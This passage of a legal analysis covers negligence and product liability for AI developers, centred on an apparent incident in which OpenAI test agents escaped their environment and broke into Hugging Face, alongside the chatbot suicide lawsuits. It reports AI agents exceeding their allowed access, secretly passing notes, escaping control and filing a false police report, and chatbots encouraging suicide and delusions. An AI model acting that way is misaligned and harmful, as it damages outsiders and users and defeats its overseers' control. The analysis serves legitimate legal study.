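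A&O Shearman's lawyers doubt the comparison with a knife, since the misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. They also cite *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal let a widow pursue a claim against a company involved in selling an old ship for scrap. Her husband had fallen to his death while breaking up the ship on a beach in Bangladesh. The judges thought it arguable that the company had created a source of danger, because it knew where the ship was likely to go and how dangerous the work there was. The lawyers still expect such duties to be very rare for general-purpose models, and think the safeguards most established developers use may be enough to show reasonable care.

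## How would a negligence claim work when an AI agent harms a stranger?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task on its own, and OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so a claim by the company would raise every element of negligence in a case where no human chose the victim.

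In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to complete their assigned tasks. OpenAI says it never intended this to happen.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) dates the break-in to July 11 and says it involved about 17,000 actions, with little or no human direction. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

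Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had no plans to sue as of August, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. He instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. If Hugging Face sued, it could demand the records through discovery.

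Others have sued over the break-in, though not for negligence. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court to forbid OpenAI from causing any more unauthorized access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST relied on the state's unfair competition and computer-crime laws and claimed that the incident had diverted work and resources. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

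On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for problems that other major developers share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident*). Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face, so the negligence claim discussed below is a hypothetical one that the company could bring.

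### Duty: which losses count?

OpenAI's duty of care would not depend on whether Hugging Face was a customer. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the family would have little trouble establishing a duty. But Hugging Face mostly lost money, and negligence law protects much less against financial loss than against physical injury or property damage.

The English Court of Appeal drew a line between property damage and pure economic loss in *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973). Workmen digging up a road had carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks, and the metal in its furnace spoiled. The court awarded £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit the factory would have made on it, because that lost profit followed from damage to the factory's own property. It refused another £1,767 for four more batches that the factory could have melted before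 the power came back, because that loss was purely economic. American courts draw much the same line.

Suppose Hugging Face spent $6 million rebuilding servers that the agents had altered, and lost $2 million of income while those servers were down. Suppose it also spent $3 million checking servers that turned out to be untouched, and $4 million on stronger defenses. If businesses that depend on its website lost $20 million, they would probably recover nothing, like the shops near the California gas leak.

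The first $8 million is the strongest part of Hugging Face's claim, but only if altered data counts as damaged property. Courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about that. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a power cut had physically damaged computers by wiping their programming, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) makes the $3 million for checking more doubtful. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass e-mails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees over nearly two years. Intel sued him for trespass to its computers. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel, four to three, because the e-mails had neither damaged the computers nor stopped them from working. Intel's staff had spent time trying to block the e-mails, but the majority held that the effort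 of keeping something out is not itself an injury to the computer.

Ramakrishnan cites *Hamidi* when discussing a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database. The model destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. Tort law gives that owner no remedy. Hugging Face is in a better position because it had to rebuild many of its systems, and it could argue that checking the rest was part of the repair. It would struggle to recover the $4 million for stronger defenses, because they leave it better protected than before.

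Computer-crime statutes allow broader recovery of such costs. California's lets a victim recover what it reasonably spent to find out whether an intruder had altered its systems, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the cost of responding to a break-in. But the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. LASST alleges that OpenAI's people either knew about the access or were willfully blind to it. According to the Independent Tribune, no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person breaks in. The federal act also expressly rules out suits for negligent software design. If Hugging Face can prove only carelessness, it may therefore have to rely on a negligence claim, which might not cover all its costs.

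Ramakrishnan calls gaps of this sort, including the one left by the fraudulent sales agent, the "remedial black-hole problem". He illustrates the absurdity with the example of a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and begins saying clever-sounding things about the market. A person who invests on the parrot's advice and loses money can't sue the trader. Current doctrine treats the makers and keepers of the parrot and of an AI agent that defrauds strangers alike, though most people would see a great difference between the two. A similar gap arises when an AI security system carelessly locks an innocent shopper in a store, because most courts recognize false imprisonment only as a deliberate wrong.

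Some incidents listed in Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit would raise the same difficulty. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. Wasted police time is a financial loss, and patients who learned that an agent had seen their records would mainly suffer distress.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. If an agent broke into a computer system, a judge would use computer-crime law to define the wrong but ask only whether the developer had been careless. The duty would have to cover testing as well as release, because OpenAI had not released the research model. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss through other people's fraud, because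 it would expose people like a programming teacher to liability if a pupil later cheated someone online.

He bases part of his argument on developers' promises to governments to guard against such behavior, which may have reduced the pressure for regulation. He also argues that a developer is unusually close to the wrong because it created both the agent and the agent's tendency to misbehave. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee was especially likely to commit fraud. A California trial judge might still hesitate, because the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for the businesses in the gas-leak case even though their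 losses were easy to foresee.

### Breach: what would a careful developer have done?

Once it had established a duty, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that OpenAI unreasonably failed to take. Delangue has suggested one, analyzing the logs of what agents do. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him as calling this "101 of agent monitoring". He said he wasn't sure why frontier labs don't do it.

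Judges have long refused to treat an industry's habits as a complete defense, which would matter if OpenAI argued, as it might, that its rivals did no better. Anthropic's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and the Independent Tribune reports that one of Meta's did the same. The rule goes back at least to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received forecasts of the storm by radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radio, and most tug owners did not supply one. Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because radios were cheap and reasonably reliable and he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

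Delangue is making much the same accusation against frontier labs. If reading the logs was affordable and would have revealed the danger, OpenAI couldn't win merely by showing that its competitors didn't read theirs either. Evidence that a competitor did read its logs would greatly help Hugging Face, just as evidence that other tugs took shelter helped the barges' owners.

OpenAI has a better defense of its decision to switch off some safeguards. A test can't measure what a model can do if the model refuses to try. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also disabled protective filters in a test to measure an agent's maximum ability. But a developer that removes one protection has to rely more on the others. OpenAI acknowledges that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the agents' conduct as unsafe. A system that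 alerted staff when an agent left the test would not necessarily have spoiled the measurement.

There were also warning signs. According to OpenAI, its agents had begun communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in the company's own systems in early July. Such signs affect which precautions the Hand formula requires. Suppose better monitoring costs $2 million and would halve the chance of a break-in that does $100 million of harm. If the chance without monitoring is 2%, monitoring prevents $1 million of expected harm, and the company can reasonably skip it. If the signs should have raised the company's estimate to 10%, monitoring prevents $5 million of expected harm, and skipping it is negligent.

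In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that it recently admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. Those episodes would help prove carelessness in July only if OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them by then.

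OpenAI has since strengthened its network controls and monitoring. American courts don't let a plaintiff use such improvements to prove that a company was careless beforehand, because that would discourage companies from making them. But the plaintiff can usually bring them up if the company claims they weren't feasible.

### Can safety frameworks and statutes set the standard?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will test for dangerous abilities and control them. A plaintiff can compare a developer's conduct with its own rules. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored.

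Courts often let jurors hear that a company broke its own safety rules, but those rules don't determine the standard of care. If they did, a company could protect itself by promising very little, while one with unusually strict rules would be negligent whenever it broke one, even if it was still safer than every other company. A company that follows its own rules can still be negligent if they are too weak.

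Statutes now require some of this. Ramakrishnan notes that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for dealing with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety law is presumptively negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim. OpenAI could answer that the harm was too small, because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Even the $100 million of computing power that Delangue requested is only a tenth of that sum. Without the presumption, Hugging Face could still offer the statute and the frameworks as evidence of what careful developers do.

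Choi's proposal to judge AI developers by professional custom, as courts judge doctors, would make the claim harder to win. Hugging Face could no longer rely on *The T.J. Hooper* and would have to show that no respectable group of AI engineers would have run the test as OpenAI did. OpenAI could point to any similar practices at other leading companies.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma proposes a profession whose members would need a license to build commercial AI systems. The profession would write technical standards and discipline members who broke them, and courts could then use those standards in malpractice suits. Engineers would also have a professional reason to refuse if a manager wanted to run an unmonitored test. The proposal would make it harder for a few competing companies to set their own level of care, but it depends on a licensing system that doesn't yet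 exist.

Both proposals fit Hugging Face's situation badly. A patient usually agrees to treatment and hopes to benefit from it, so it is easier to accept the profession's view of how much risk is reasonable. Hugging Face did not agree to OpenAI's test, and AI engineers' customs are a poor guide to how much risk the engineers may impose on outsiders.

### Causation: can the developer blame someone else?

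OpenAI's admission about its guardrails would help Hugging Face show that better monitoring would have made a difference. The attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days, so an alert on the first day might have prevented much of the damage, even if it came too late to stop the agents from getting in.

OpenAI can't avoid liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it bars the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law may not change the result in many negligence cases, because that defense would probably have failed anyway, but it prevents companies from spending years in court trying to establish an exception.

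Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove that the developer was careless. The developer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, as the Independent Tribune points out. LASST uses the law more ambitiously, to attribute the agents' hacking to OpenAI under the computer-crime statute. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because AB 316 removes a defense without establishing knowledge.

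Other people's carelessness can reduce what OpenAI pays. If a California jury decided that Hugging Face's own poor security was 20% to blame, Hugging Face would recover 20% less. Outside contractors may also be liable. Meta attributes its incident to a mistake by Irregular, a company that tests Meta's models, so the victim might sue both companies.

A developer is harder to hold liable when a person uses a model to commit a crime. An unforeseeable crime by someone else usually breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The chain holds if the danger of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's apartment can still be liable if the stranger burgles it.

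Courts ruled differently in two groups of terrorism cases. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that had made the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claims, partly because it thought the companies could not have foreseen the bombing. Airlines, however, screen passengers because some might be hijackers, and in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to sue airlines over careless screening.

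Like fertilizer, a frontier developer's models are mostly put to innocent uses, but the developer also runs safeguards intended to stop criminals. Ramakrishnan considers a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by persuading a model that she wants to defend against one. He argues that her deception should not protect the developer if the developer had no reasonable system for spotting suspicious conversations. The victims would also have to show that the model gave her real help. If she could easily have found the same instructions in a library, the developer's carelessness might have made no difference.

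Thieves might also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. A victim would then have to show that the developer's poor security led to the theft, and that the theft led to the injury. California courts have usually refused to hold a car owner liable for leaving the keys inside when a thief takes the car and hits someone. But in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the state's Supreme Court did not apply that rule to an unlocked bulldozer. Young men who had been drinking started it, couldn't stop it and abandoned it, and it crashed into a house. The court thought that a bulldozer was especially tempting to intruders and especially dangerous in unskilled hands. A frontier model is a good candidate for the same treatment, particularly if its developer has warned the public about what criminals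 could do with it.

Some developers deliberately publish their weights so that anyone can download and modify the model, and they can't recall the copies. Ramakrishnan thinks a victim should plausibly have a claim if the developer made no effort to train the model against dangerous answers. He is much less sure about a claim against a developer whose safeguards somebody else removed, because liability might make open release too expensive. The developer could hardly call the removal unforeseeable, since people often strip the safeguards from open models, so the dispute would be about whether publishing the model was reasonable. The benefits to researchers and small companies might justify a modest risk of fraud, but probably not a substantial risk of a pandemic.

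### Can the agents' behavior prove carelessness?

Much of the evidence about the break-in is in OpenAI's files. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general ordered the company in August to keep everything related to the break-in. Hugging Face would also need experts to explain the files, and such experts may be hard to find. As Ramakrishnan points out, former employees of frontier labs founded many of the leading organizations that test models independently. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old employers, and their organizations need the labs' cooperation to do their work.

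He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, based on an old rule about accidents that seldom happen without carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking below. The court let him recover damages without proving what the staff had done wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses when people are careful. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

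Under Ramakrishnan's version, a plaintiff who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could get to a jury without expert evidence or any other proof of breach. The jury could then find the developer careless, but wouldn't have to. Courts might define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. They might also include behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

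Hugging Face could satisfy either definition. OpenAI might object that it had asked the agents to carry out cyberattacks and they had only attacked the wrong target. That objection seems weak, because a demolition company could make the same one after knocking down the house next door.

A stronger objection is that even careful developers will have some malfunctions. If a well-made model behaves outrageously in one of every 100 million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it each day, it will behave outrageously ten times a day. One such conversation is much weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel, but jurors who hear mainly about the victim may treat it as conclusive. The developer could show them its error rate and its precautions, but only by going to trial. The inference of carelessness is more convincing in Hugging Face's case, because hundreds of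 agents took part in an attack that lasted for days.

Other scholars would make developers vicariously liable for their models, as employers are for their staff. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist at work, the employer pays even if it chose and trained the driver well. Vicarious liability for AI would fill many of the gaps that Ramakrishnan identifies. The victim of a fraudulent agent could recover because a human fraudster would have been liable. It would help less with the cost of checking undamaged computers, since Intel lost its case even though the defendant, Hamidi, was human.

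Ramakrishnan would rather develop negligence law than treat AI agents like employees. An employer is normally liable only for wrongs connected with the employee's work, so if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger on an unrelated matter, this rule might leave no one liable. A model is also no longer working for its developer once someone else has downloaded it. OpenAI would have trouble using either argument against Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself and says they were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

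Vicarious liability could also make the result depend on irrelevant technical details. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe. If the model made up the answer, a court might find the model negligent. If it reasonably relied on a faulty database that the developer supplied, the model would not have been negligent, even though the developer might have been very careless. Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, even where checking users' identities would prevent more harm, because the training makes the model itself look careful.

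It is also unclear what would make a model negligent. A court could compare its mistakes with those of human professionals, but that comparison stops being useful once nearly all of them use the same model. If most doctors rely on one system for a diagnosis, their error rate will be almost identical to the system's. An AI assistant that runs an entire house and accidentally burns it down may have no sensible human comparison.

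These are good reasons not to ask whether a model was careless, but they are much weaker when a model does something that would be a deliberate wrong if a human did it. Ramakrishnan accepts that an AI pursuing goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He adds that other companies, such as a testing firm or data supplier, might also be at fault, and that they may not be the agent's employer in any sense. But courts could apply ordinary negligence to those firms while holding the developer vicariously liable. The larger objection is that vicarious liability would make OpenAI pay for a break-in like this one even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas under the malfunction doctrine it could still persuade a jury that it had been careful.

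## Is an AI model a product, and what have the chatbot lawsuits decided?

Lawyers who sue over chatbots usually claim both negligence and product liability. With a product claim, the jury would examine the chatbot instead of the company's conduct, so the plaintiff could avoid the hardest part of a negligence case, such as finding out which manager skipped a test or what the engineers knew at the time. The plaintiff can also bring a product claim against any business that sold the product, and against the maker of a defective part. The advantage over negligence is limited, though, because AI cases mostly concern design, where product liability is often close to negligence.

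A product liability claim fails if the chatbot is not a product. The latest *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if people buy and use them in a similar way. Services don't qualify, so a patient injured by a surgeon's mistake has to prove that the surgeon was careless.

Ideas and information don't qualify either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to tell them which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim because it concerned the book's contents rather than the physical book. Ten years earlier, the same court had accepted that a flight chart was a defective product after its misleading layout contributed to a crash near Las Vegas. The judges in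 *Winter* explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, and suggested that software might be one too.

The woman in the painkiller case is in much the same position as the mushroom hunters. She will have to prove negligence if a court treats the chatbot as an interactive reference book, but she can claim that it was defective if the court treats it as an instrument, like the chart.

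OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Courts have typically seen software that way (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). ChatGPT resembles a service in that it runs on OpenAI's computers, changes often, and gives different users slightly different answers. But OpenAI supplies the same few models to hundreds of millions of people, who can neither inspect them nor bargain over their design. Judges have long given reasons like these for strict liability, and those reasons apply whether people buy a program on a disc or use it through a website. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products.

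### Is a chatbot defective if it encourages suicide?

In a hypothetical case, a student starts using a chatbot for homework and later tells it that he wants to die. Over several weeks, the chatbot agrees that his life is not worth living and advises him not to tell his parents. He kills himself, and his parents claim that the chatbot's design was defective.

The parents have a good case under the consumer-expectations test, since hardly anyone expects a homework helper to talk a boy into suicide. The company might reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, which excluded a technical dispute about how parts of a car should hold up in a particular crash. Jurors don't need an expert to know that a chatbot shouldn't encourage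 a boy to die, though they might need one if the parents complained only that it had missed subtle hints.

Under the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, the parents must in many states describe a safer, feasible alternative. They could propose that when a user seems suicidal, the chatbot end the conversation, give the number of a crisis line, or alert a minor's parents. The company would answer that it can't identify such users reliably. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A detector that spotted 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people at risk and 8 million who were not.

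Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the company responds to them. Showing 8 million people a phone number they don't need does little harm, but alerting their families or ending their conversations could hurt them, especially those who have nobody else to talk to. The parents would therefore do better to propose a mild response, such as having the chatbot keep talking but never agree that the boy should die.

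The parents would still have to prove that this was feasible, which the National Law Review expects to be difficult in AI cases. An engineer can fit a different fuel tank to a car and repeat the crash test, but retraining a model to change one behavior may change others. The parents' best evidence might be that a rival's model, or another version of the same one, responded properly to the same messages.

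Many of the important chatbot cases began in California and Florida, where the law on defective design is fairly favorable to plaintiffs. California lets them use either test for a design defect. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In strict liability cases, California courts also let plaintiffs show jurors the improvements the company made after the injury, but plaintiffs can't use that evidence to prove negligence. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to require plaintiffs to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

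Under either test, the parents must prove that the chatbot caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had the person in its care or caused an impulse the person couldn't control. The company would also look for other causes in the boy's life, such as an illness or trouble at school.

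### What did the judge decide in *Garcia*?

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was fourteen when he killed himself in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and had become attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the boy arguably took the character's replies as encouragement to commit suicide. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google had developed the underlying technology before the founders left Google to start Character Technologies.

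On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, taking Garcia's allegations as true. She let the wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims proceed, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports. Claims of deceptive marketing and unjust enrichment also survived. She dismissed the claims against Alphabet. She also dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough.

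Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products, but held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app didn't check users' ages and gave them no proper way to report trouble. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

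Goldman, a law professor who thinks the ruling endangers the whole AI industry, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design choices are themselves a form of expression. He is partly right. A missing age check is easy to describe without mentioning anything a character said, but when plaintiffs complain that a model flatters people and agrees with their delusions, the alleged defect is almost entirely what the model says. This matters a lot to frontier developers, who make the model but often not the app.

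Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites verify their visitors' ages. The decision doesn't settle what the government may require of a general-purpose chatbot.

Conway's treatment of Google could affect any company that supplies models to others. She let Garcia argue that Google made a component of the app, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying model and helped to build it into the product. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Garcia pointed to Google's 2021 decision not to release the technology, after employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Goldman replies that Google or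 Character Technologies may have fixed the problem before the app came out, a possibility that Conway could not consider at that stage. Even so, the employees had warned of something close to the harm that Garcia alleged, so their warning helped her far more than a general one about superintelligence would have.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) records that Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, without disclosing the terms. No jury considered whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

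### Do free speech and Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

Character Technologies' main defense in *Garcia* was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through awards of damages. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* supports the company's claim that courts have consistently dismissed suits over speech that allegedly led minors to commit suicide or homicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, parents sued over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. A California appeal court held that the First Amendment barred the claim.

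Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case. This left the question open, though Courthouse News reported that she had decided the output is not speech. She also allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes her analysis as cursory. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and cites an Illinois ruling that dismissed claims over the allegedly addictive game Roblox on First Amendment grounds.

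Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's words are speech in some sense, but that wouldn't settle the case, because the First Amendment doesn't protect everything people say to each other. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. A chatbot that urges a particular boy to die after he has described his plans behaves much more like Carter than like Osbourne, who sang to millions of listeners at once and knew nothing about any of them. The company's best reply is that Carter meant what she said, whereas nobody at the company intended the message or knew about it.

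A company has a much stronger free-speech defense when its chatbot gives out facts that anyone could look up. OpenAI relies on this in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that a chatbot company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. A widow whose husband died in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. If he asked only for facts he could have found in a library, OpenAI may well win. The analogy with a library is much weaker if ChatGPT adapted its answers to what it should have recognized as plans for a massacre.

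Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. A chatbot company seems to fit that definition, because its model composes the reply. The company could argue that the model only rearranges what other people have written. That argument might succeed when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it poorly describes a conversation that nobody has had before.

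No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, so Judge Conway had no reason to rule on it. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, overstates the record by writing that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots.

Both defenses give plaintiffs a reason to challenge a chatbot's design rather than its words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company, because the parents were suing it as the filter's designer, not as the publisher of anyone's message.

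### What has happened in the suits against OpenAI?

Frances and Pierre, two psychiatrists, discuss the early cases in a 2026 interview. Pierre says there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and that seven of the ten people at the center of them had died by suicide. By June 2026, Stan had counted more than twenty suits against OpenAI alone.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April. They claim strict liability and negligence for ChatGPT's design and for failure to warn, as well as unfair business practices. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never stopped the conversations. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI replies that ChatGPT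 directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times. Those referrals help OpenAI show that it had safeguards, but they also help the Raines show that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversations.

On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman. Four concern the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT gave them delusions. The plaintiffs' petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective because it flattered users, imitated human empathy, stored intimate details about them and kept prompting them to continue. OpenAI could in principle have designed these features differently,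 but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the features caused the harm.

In the four death cases, the families also claim that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide. If they proved this, the court would presume that OpenAI had been negligent. But they would have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, and plaintiffs who rely on computer-crime statutes face the same difficulty when an AI agent breaks into a system.

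The victim in *First County Bank v. OpenAI* was not the chatbot's user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank, as executor of her estate, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Its claims include strict liability and negligence. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict product claims since 1969, so her estate can bring one. Causation is harder to prove, because OpenAI can blame both Soelberg's crime and his mental illness.

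Soelberg's own estate has sued over his suicide in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case in favor of the state one, and he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he doubted the state case would resolve every issue, because it concerns Adams's killing, not her son's death. Courthouse News adds that Seeborg accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. The ruling concerned which court should hear the case and gives little indication of who will win.

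On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge put twelve state cases under common management, including *Raine*, *First County Bank* and the seven from November. OpenAI had supported this, while the Raines and the bank had opposed it. The order paused the cases until a new judge took over. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The judges have not yet decided in these cases whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would require testimony from at least twenty corporate witnesses and fifteen experts.

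Plaintiffs have also begun to allege other kinds of harm. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the tort of handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. The order gave her some protection within days, but the judge has not ruled that OpenAI was liable.

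In October 2026, the nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old whose father alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced the boy that death was freedom. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say the chatbot made them psychotic. A North Carolina couple has brought a product claim against Google, alleging that Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their thirteen-year-old daughter in planning her suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

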